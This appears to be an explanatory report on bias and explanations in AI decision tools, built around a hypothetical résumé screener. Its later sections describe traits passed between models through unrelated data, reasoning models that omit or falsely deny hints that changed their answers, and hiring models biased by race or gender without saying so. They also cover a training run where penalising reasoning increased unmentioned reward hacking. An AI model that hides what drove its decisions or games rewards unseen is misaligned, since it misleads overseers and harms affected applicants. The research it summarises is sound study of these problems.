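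Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied a system that estimated the emotional tone of people's writing. Participants expected a more transparent version to work better, but changed their minds after using it. The researchers suggest that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be good advice for teaching someone to use an app, but someone checking a hiring tool for bias needs to see those errors.

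A chat interface might help by making questions easier to ask. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Some used a dashboard that offered several types of explanation on demand. Others got them through a chat interface, where they could ask which of the applicant's details had mattered most, what would happen if a detail were different, or what was the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

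People who used the chat interface understood the system slightly better and trusted it slightly more than people who used the dashboard. But both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, especially when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that exploring the explanations gave people the illusion of understanding described earlier. A language model's fluent answers may have made the reasons sound more convincing without making the advice any better.

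In the newer version of the résumé tool, a recruiter could ask what would happen if an applicant who scored 62 had a postcode that the tool did not penalise. The answer, 67, would reveal the five-point deduction. The obvious weakness was that the recruiter would have to think of the postcode first, and a recruiter who had done so would already be partway to finding the problem.

### When nothing looks wrong

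Users may not read an explanation even when it is already on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats, but found that participants often hardly looked at the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came alone or with highlighted data, a bar chart or a text explanation.

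In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, asking participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87 per cent didn't follow the instruction. Some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew to be wrong. But most probably missed it, apparently because the case was the easiest in the set, everyone had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues also admit that they hid the instruction too well.

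Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which is a sensible way to save effort. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people hurry through easy cases.

People paid more attention when the AI disagreed with them, but the explanations did little to help them judge who was right. They switched to the AI's answer in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. Text explanations were particularly persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched in 77 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 73 per cent where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after people saw the AI's suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would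 have produced about the same accuracy, since the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

The participants were paid to take part online and their choices had no consequences for the students, so professionals might read more carefully. Still, the pattern fits what the RIMA users said about looking for reasons when a recommendation seemed wrong. It also shows that users who don't suspect a problem have little reason to ask for more detail, which is the main difficulty with leaving the choice to them.

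Machine bias makes this worse because a biased recommendation may not look odd. Even a recruiter who doesn't share the prejudice in the tool's data will see a number that seems plausible for the applicant.

Suppose the résumé tool wrongly rejects 40 applicants because of their postcodes, and only four of these rejections surprise the recruiter. If the recruiter opens the full calculation for half of the surprising cases and one in twenty of the rest, they will see it for about four of the 40 (two surprising ones and roughly two others). They won't see it for the other 36 or so, even though it is accurate and one click away every time.

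### Prompts, pauses and triggers

The easiest remedy is a prompt. A general one, such as "Would you like to see the full calculation?", only offers the same thing as the button, and a busy recruiter will soon learn to dismiss it. A specific one, such as "Postcode lowered this score by 5 points. Is that relevant to the job?", is harder to ignore and points out a possible bias even if the recruiter doesn't suspect one. But someone has to list in advance the inputs that trigger such a prompt, as they do when giving certain inputs their own line.

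A system can make users pause before accepting advice even if no one knows where the bias is. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation. People either made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they clicked. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the recommendation with an explanation did, but people liked them less. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others did.

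The benefit of the third design may not carry over to layered explanations, although both give people something on demand. In the third design, people saw only the case until they clicked for the advice, so they had to think about the case first. With a layered explanation, users already have the recommendation and must click to find reasons to doubt it, so the extra effort goes into checking the advice rather than getting it.

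Every participant in Spillner and colleagues' analysis decided before seeing the AI's answer, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer about half the time. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Deciding first can therefore replace some overreliance on the AI with underreliance, and it slows down every case.

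A tool could instead open the deeper layer automatically in selected cases. For example, the recruiter could record a judgement first, and the full calculation would appear whenever the tool's recommendation differed. People are most willing to read the detail in these cases, but they already spend more time on them. The calculation also wouldn't open automatically when the recruiter and the tool made the same unfair judgement.

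Uncertainty could also trigger a more detailed explanation, which would work well for some biases. With the résumé tool's cut-off at 60, a five-point deduction for postcode can change the outcome only for people who score 55 to 59 after it. If the tool showed the full calculation for every score within five points of the cut-off, the recruiter would see every deduction that kept someone from getting an interview.

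If the deduction is 20 points instead, many of the people it harms will score in the 40s, which the tool treats as clear rejections, and their calculations will stay closed. So this trigger is best at revealing small biases and can miss large ones. A trigger based on a model's reported confidence can also miss bias, because a model can report high confidence in an unfair recommendation.

A random trigger would avoid these gaps. If the tool opened the full calculation for a quarter of all applicants, regardless of the score or the recruiter's opinion of it, the deduction would appear in about ten of the 40 unfair rejections. To see those ten, the recruiter would have to read many unremarkable calculations, and read them more closely than Spillner and colleagues' participants read theirs.

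## Why can the explanation of one recommendation miss a learned bias?

Explanations can misstate what a model did, but even accurate ones can fail to reveal a bias. A recruiter could carefully read the full, correct calculation behind every applicant's score and still miss a bias, because each calculation shows only what the finished tool did with one applicant. Most biases come from choices people made while building the tool or deciding where to use it.

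In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) reviewed 100 papers on reducing bias in AI. They trace this bias to human decisions at every stage, from choosing the problem to putting the system into use.

### How bias gets into a system

The best-known case in hiring is an experimental tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), which draws on a Reuters report, the tool learned from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 it was clear that the tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. The Star's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reported that Amazon's own machine-learning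 specialists discovered this.

This sample did not represent the people Amazon might have hired. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that an unrepresentative sample can create false links between a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, and other characteristics that matter for the task. These links closely resemble the ones that past prejudice leaves in data, so it can be hard to tell from the data alone whether the sample or the prejudice produced them.

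Prejudice can also enter through the labels, which are the recorded answers that a model learns to reproduce, such as "hired" or "rejected". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives an example from criminal justice, where arrests are often used to measure crime. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour. A model that learns from the records of a racist justice system may predict that white defendants are less likely to reoffend than Black defendants, as *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* notes, citing work by Angwin and colleagues.

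Sometimes the records are accurate but the designers chose the wrong thing for the model to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The algorithm predicted the future cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

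*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the algorithm's manufacturer then found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

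A model can also learn a shortcut, an input that predicts the target without having much to do with it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries helped predict strokes because they identify people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

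Designers make many other choices that affect the result. The National Academies committee cites a study that found at least ten important subjective decisions in the design of machine-learning algorithms, and it found no accepted way to evaluate them. Even the choice of a language model can matter. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. When the models evaluated the résumés, most favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

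In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. An employer could introduce this bias just by picking a popular product. Telling the models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining the votes of several models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent.

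Finally, a system may work well until someone uses it in conditions unlike those it learned from, as with the military system that had learned only one adversary's tactics. The résumé tool's deduction for living 31 km from the office may likewise have been reasonable when everyone commuted, but it makes no sense for a job that people do from home.

### What an accurate explanation leaves out

Some of these biases would be obvious from a single case. Amazon's tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", according to the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, and most recruiters would object if they saw that deduction. The tool also marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, but a recruiter who didn't recognise a college's name might assume the deduction reflected the quality of its teaching.

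Other biased inputs look reasonable. If a doctor had asked why the health algorithm gave a patient a low score, a truthful answer could have been that the patient's care was likely to cost little, which sounds like a sign of good health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect years of inadequate treatment. Similarly, if a language model favours its own prose, a truthful explanation of its decision might be that it gave a résumé credit for clear writing.

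#### Proxies

A model can treat groups differently without using gender or ethnicity if it uses proxies for them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* lists postcode as a proxy for race, length of credit history for age, and university for gender. Several weak proxies can combine to form a strong one.

In the first résumé example, 30 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men had a long career gap. If equal numbers of men and women apply, an applicant with a gap is three times as likely to be a woman as a man, so the probability that the applicant is a woman is 75 per cent. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men have worked part-time, and that within each sex, part-time work is equally common in people with and without gaps. An applicant with both features is then twelve times as likely to be a woman as a man (3 × 4), and the probability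 rises to about 92 per cent.

A tool that deducts a few points for each feature therefore deducts points mostly from women. Its explanation of one score would accurately list two small deductions, both of which a recruiter might defend. The recruiter would need to know how common each feature is among men and women to see the problem, and the explanation doesn't include those rates.

#### Missing data

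An explanation lists the inputs that affected a score, so it leaves out anything the tool never learned to use. Suppose an applicant has a foreign bookkeeping qualification that was too rare in the training data for the tool to give it any weight. Other applicants get four points for a bookkeeping certificate, but this applicant gets none, and the breakdown of their score doesn't mention the qualification. A recruiter who compared the breakdown with the résumé might notice the omission, but nothing in the breakdown would point to it.

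People missing from an employer's hiring data are harder to notice than missing qualifications. If the employer has never hired anyone with a long career gap, it has no record of how well such people do the job, so the tool has no evidence that could correct the points it deducts for gaps. The explanation can't show that this evidence is missing.

#### Accuracy measured against a flawed label

A high accuracy figure does not show that the résumé tool is fair, because developers usually measure accuracy against the same kind of labels that the model learned from. Suppose a supplier tests two versions of the tool on 100 past decisions, in ten of which recruiters unfairly rejected a good applicant with a career gap. A version that copies every decision is 100 per cent accurate. A fairer version that would have interviewed those ten people, but otherwise agrees with the recruiters, is only 90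 per cent accurate, so a supplier who chooses by accuracy will choose the biased version.

The health algorithm had the same problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The mistake was to treat use of care as a measure of need, and testing how well the model predicts costs cannot detect that.

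### How many cases would a user need to see?

A user who can't find the bias in any one explanation might still notice a pattern over many cases. How many it takes depends mainly on the size of the bias.

Suppose the résumé tool accepts 90 per cent of qualified applicants from group A and 60 per cent of those from group B. A recruiter who sees only a few of each might observe a gap by chance even if the tool treated the groups alike. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously when it is at least two standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much the observed gap typically varies by chance. With *n* qualified applicants from each group, and acceptance rates *a* and *b*, it is:

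√{[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / *n*}

Setting the gap, *a* − *b*, equal to two standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 4 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates for groups A and B | 90% and 60% | 90% and 85% |
| *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) | 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 | 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 |
| (*a* − *b*)² | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
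| Qualified applicants needed from each group | 14.7, so about 15 | 348, so about 350 |

The gap in the second column is a sixth of the size, but detecting it takes more than twenty times as many applicants. These applicant counts are too low for reliable detection, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true gap about as often as it is larger. A recruiter with exactly this many applicants has only about an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors, and would need roughly twice as many for a four-in-five chance. The formula is also only approximate for groups as small as 15.

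Only qualified applicants count towards these totals. Suppose one applicant in five belongs to group B and one in four from either group is qualified. The recruiter must then process about 300 applications to see 15 qualified people from group B, and about 7,000 to see 350. At forty applications a morning, that takes seven or eight mornings for the large gap and 175 for the small one. If several recruiters share the work, each sees only part of the pattern.

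The recruiter also has to know who was qualified, because overall acceptance rates can hide the bias. Suppose 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B are qualified, and the tool accepts only qualified applicants. If it accepts 90 per cent of the qualified applicants in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B, it accepts 36 per cent of each group overall. Yet a qualified applicant from group B is four times as likely to be rejected as one from group A.

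Using the tool's own scores to decide who is qualified would assume that the scores are fair. An employer can see how well its hires do the job, but it rarely learns anything more about the applicants it rejected. To judge the tool properly, someone would have to assess a sample of rejected applicants independently.

Lastly, someone has to count the results for each group, and the records may not include the groups. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* used real loan data that had no gender column, because US law does not let lenders consider gender in loan decisions, and had to add an artificial one for its experiment. A rule that keeps gender out of a model can also keep it out of the data that people need to check the model. Few recruiters would do this counting in their heads, which is the main argument for having the system display results over many cases.

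### Would disclosing the training data settle the matter?

If explanations of single cases reveal too little, a supplier could publish all the data the system learned from. This would expose some biases. For example, anyone with Amazon's old CVs could have estimated how many came from men, and anyone who saw that the health algorithm learned from costs could have asked whether costs reflect need.

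Disclosing the training data would help less with the other routes. A column of past rejections looks the same whether the recruiters were fair or not. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, recognising historical bias requires understanding how people produced the data over time. Disclosure also can't restore people who are missing from the records, and most of the designers' choices are not in the data.

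Research on "subliminal learning" has shown that an expert can't always find a bias by reading the data that caused it, even with plenty of time.

#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises their main experiment. Cloud's team told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to owls and trained a second copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training. In a similar experiment, a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies passed them on to its student through numbers.

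Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead. Their teacher models paraphrased statements on subjects such as microscopes, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. But the effect varied between animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

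Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example closer to discrimination in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Student models then learned from about 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences. An auditor who read all of this training data would have found only numbers, with no names or French. Yet the students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names that the teacher had learned, and never for prompts with men's names or no name.

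In the main version of this experiment, the students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. A student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent.

#### When it happens

The most important condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that skill at counting letters passed between copies of one model but not to a different model.

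A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to expect the effect between copies. If the student shares the teacher's starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for owls. The same numbers do not have this effect on a different model, because it represents ideas differently. This explains many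 of the results, but Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the skills their students acquired were too broad for a single shift of this kind to reproduce.

The effect can also be unreliable. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found in *Subliminal Steering* that the original method passed on a preference in only one of the four models they tested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect usually weakened or disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

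The effect can occur without LoRA, a low-compute training method that allows only limited changes to a model, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. This corrects Nief and colleagues, who also concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, it disappeared when training could change the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that the amount of data mattered. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student whose training could change the whole model named cats as its favourite animal only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the most restricted version of LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, the preference passed on strongly either way. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

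The difference between 3 and 87 per cent is a particular problem for disclosing the data, because both students learned from the same data. Someone who had all of it but didn't know the training method could not have predicted which student would acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues recommend that people who audit AI-generated data also consider how developers will use it.

None of these experiments involved a real hiring tool, and most dealt with harmless preferences. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters for commercial systems. It is more likely to matter for a résumé tool whose language model was trained on the output of another copy of the same model than for a tool that adds up points. Suppliers of the first kind of tool should at least disclose which model generated the training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of this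 and testing that model for unwanted traits.

Developers can also look for hidden traits in the student. Egan and colleagues trained copies of a model on several kinds of data from one teacher and compared how the copies changed. Because the tasks differed, a change that appeared in all the copies probably reflected the teacher's hidden trait. When the researchers exaggerated this change, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. The method found the preference without anyone specifying what to look for. But it always produces some result, which a person then has to interpret. It also requires access to the model's internal settings, so a recruiter could not use it.

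### Systems that change after people start using them

Even a complete account of a system's biases can go out of date, because many suppliers update their models and some systems keep learning from new cases. Each new explanation may be accurate for the current version, but the user's understanding of the tool and any earlier audit may still reflect an older one.

New data can also reinforce an old bias. Suppose the résumé tool learns every month from recruiters' latest decisions. It deducts points for career gaps, and recruiters who trust the score often reject more applicants with gaps as a result. The next month's data then contain more of these rejections, which reinforce the deduction. The National Academies committee warns that human and AI biases can feed into each other in this way, with effects that are hard to predict. In its 2022 report, it found that existing techniques could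 explain biases only after they had emerged, and it called for research into detecting them earlier in systems that keep learning.

The effects of a tool's bias can change even if the tool doesn't. A screening model's preference for its own writing has no effect on hiring while every applicant writes without help, but once some applicants start using the same model, they gain an advantage. Xu, Li and Jiang suggest that if this persisted, most applicants could end up writing in the style a popular model prefers, but they did not test this over repeated rounds of hiring.

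Regular updates also make it harder to detect a bias by counting. On the earlier assumptions, a recruiter who processes forty applications on each of twenty mornings will see about 40 qualified applicants from group B each month. That is enough to detect the 30-point gap before the next monthly update. Detecting the five-point gap would require 350 such applicants, which would take nearly nine months, and the recruiter's count would then mix decisions from nine versions of the tool.

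## Can an explanation omit or misstate what the model did?

In the résumé tool, the full layer is the calculation itself, so it can't be wrong about where a score came from. Most current models are too complicated to explain this way. Instead, a second program estimates which inputs mattered, or a language model writes out its own reasons, and either account may differ from what happened inside the model.

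An explanation can be unfaithful by leaving out an input that changed the result or by naming one that didn't. An unfaithful explanation can still sound right. For example, "strong payroll experience" is a believable reason to interview someone for a payroll job, whether or not experience affected the score.

### Changing the postcode

Researchers usually test faithfulness without inspecting the model's internals. They change one input, run the model again, check whether the output changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

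Suppose the supplier replaces the résumé tool's simple sum with a neural network, and a separate program explains the scores. An applicant scores 62. A tester copies the application, changes only the postcode, and the copy scores 67. The original postcode therefore lowered the score by five points compared with the new one. The tester then checks whether the explanation included the postcode's effect.

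| | Explanation lists the postcode | Explanation doesn't list it |
|---|---|---|
| Score moves | Passes this test | Omission |
| Score stays the same | False alarm | Passes this test |

The test can go wrong in several ways. A tester who sees only the recommendation will miss the change from 62 to 67, because both scores lead to an interview. For an applicant on 58, the same swap would turn a rejection into an interview. A language model may also give different answers to the same résumé, so the tester needs many pairs to separate the effect of the postcode from chance. If the application still lists the old home town, the model may infer the neighbourhood from that, and the score then stays the same even though the model uses location.

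An explanation and a test can also disagree when both are right. Suppose the model deducts six points only from people who have both a certain postcode and a career gap. Changing either one restores all six points. But the attribution method SHAP would assign −3 to each when comparing an applicant who has both with someone who has neither. A difference in the size of an effect is therefore weaker evidence that an explanation is unfaithful than an input missing from the explanation.

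### Explanations computed after the fact

An explanation is "post hoc" if a separate method produces it for a model that is already trained. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already suspect. A spurious signal is a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray that happens to predict the diagnosis.

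They trained image models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some models, they added an artificial mark (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image in one category. They then added the mark to images from other categories. They counted a model as relying on the mark if it moved more than 85 per cent of these images into the marked category, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent. From this, they knew what a correct explanation would look like.

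They compared three kinds of explanation:

- *Feature attribution*, in four versions, highlights the parts of an image that mattered most.
- *Concept activation* measures how far the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes.
- *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about a visible mark and used images that contained it, the first two kinds of method generally picked it out. They did poorly on the blur even then. When the researchers examined only ordinary images, as a user who had never heard of the mark might do, none of the methods reliably revealed a problem. Concept activation is poorly suited to finding an unknown mark because the user must name a concept before the method can test it.

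The attribution methods also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each highlighted image with the correct one for a model that relied on the tag, using a scale where 1 means that two images look identical. The four versions scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for bone-age models that relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that ignored it. With the dog photographs, one version scored higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). Highlighting on a suspicious object is therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

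Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
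|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made unwarned participants a little more doubtful about the defective model, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting it. Those who saw the ranked training images doubted the sound model just as much. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation clearly rejected the defective model.

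A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some of these methods may be effective for unknown signals after all. Both papers compare explanations of models that rely on a signal with explanations of models that don't. A supplier could train a second model for such a comparison, but a recruiter has only the model they are using.

These experiments all used images. A list of named inputs should make some shortcuts easier to find, since "postcode −5" is easier to interpret than a patch of highlighted pixels. A preference for a certain writing style would be harder to find, as the blur was. A supplier can also deliberately make post hoc explanations hide a biased input.

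### Reasons that language models write

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model's answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

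Turpin and colleagues (2023) obtained the best-known early result, which Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They gave models worked examples with a pattern in the position of the right answers, or suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted towards the pattern or the suggestion, but the models never mentioned either in their reasoning and justified the new answers on other grounds.

Reasoning models, which write longer chains of thought, can also leave out what influenced their answers. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

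These rates are low, but they may still be higher than those of ordinary language models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced them. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

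Even the rate for one model depends on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For instance, a judge has to decide whether a passing reference to the professor counts as admitting that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

Some explanations were false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints had demonstrably changed their answers. A recruiter who read a similar denial about postcodes might stop checking whether they had influenced the recommendation.

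### Hiring decisions with no mention of race or gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on a task much closer to the résumé tool's. They gave the models real résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the applicant. They also told every model not to discriminate.

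With short, simple prompts, the instructions almost eliminated bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had another language model review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, had changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned the applicant's race or gender in these cases either.

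Asking for reasons did affect the decisions, though. In one setting, three models had racial biases of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable bias when they reasoned first. The bias returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective. So a chain of thought may reduce a bias in some conditions and fail to reveal it in others.

### Searching for biases that models don't mention

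Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search, so nobody had to list the biases in advance. A language model reads about 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the attribute more prominent and one that weakens or removes it. The model under test decides on both versions. Another language model then reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ.

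To apply the search to the résumé tool, a tester might create two versions of each of 1,000 applications, one with a postcode from area A and one with a postcode from area B. Suppose the tool makes the same decision for both versions in 930 pairs. In 50 pairs, only the area A version gets an interview, and in 20, only the area B version does. The difference in interview rates is (50 − 20) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

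To check that this isn't chance, the researchers use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different decisions:

(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

For a single attribute, any result above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But testing 100 attributes at that level would produce about five false discoveries, so the tester has to raise the threshold to about 12.1. The postcode's result is still above it. If the postcode appears as a factor in the reasoning for only 7 of the 70 pairs (10 per cent), it counts as an unmentioned bias, because Arcuschin and colleagues set the limit at 30 per cent.

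They applied the method to seven models and three kinds of decision. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, usually without citing either attribute. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. They also found preferences that few auditors would have thought to check for. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

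A sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan application. When the model rejected one version, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle. When it approved the other, it said that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

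Every model was influenced by some attribute that it rarely mentioned in its reasoning, but the models varied widely in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In the loan task, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers' method is better at finding omissions than false denials, because it counts such a dismissal as a mention and would not flag the attribute even if it had changed the decision.

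To measure how much the search misses, the researchers planted biases in a model. The search found 85 per cent of those that the model was instructed to conceal. In real use, it can find only the attributes that a language model proposes. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidates for this reason. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, so a person still has to judge whether each shift is unfair.

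### Training can remove the mention and keep the behaviour

A Google training run suggests that penalising a model during training for writing remarks such as "this postcode is a bad sign" can backfire. Google analysed the run to estimate the effects of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. It looked at reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google did not use the run for any released model. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

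In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. A model can avoid a penalty for its remarks by behaving better or by writing less about what it does, and the second may be easier to learn.

Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward calculation during Claude Mythos's training, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error may or may not have made those models' reasoning less faithful, and a user of a hiring tool built on one of them could not check.

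### What another layer can recover

Young's results show that much of what a model acknowledges in its full reasoning can be missing from the shorter text in the layer above it. Words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young counted keywords for this comparison, so the figures include some passing mentions.

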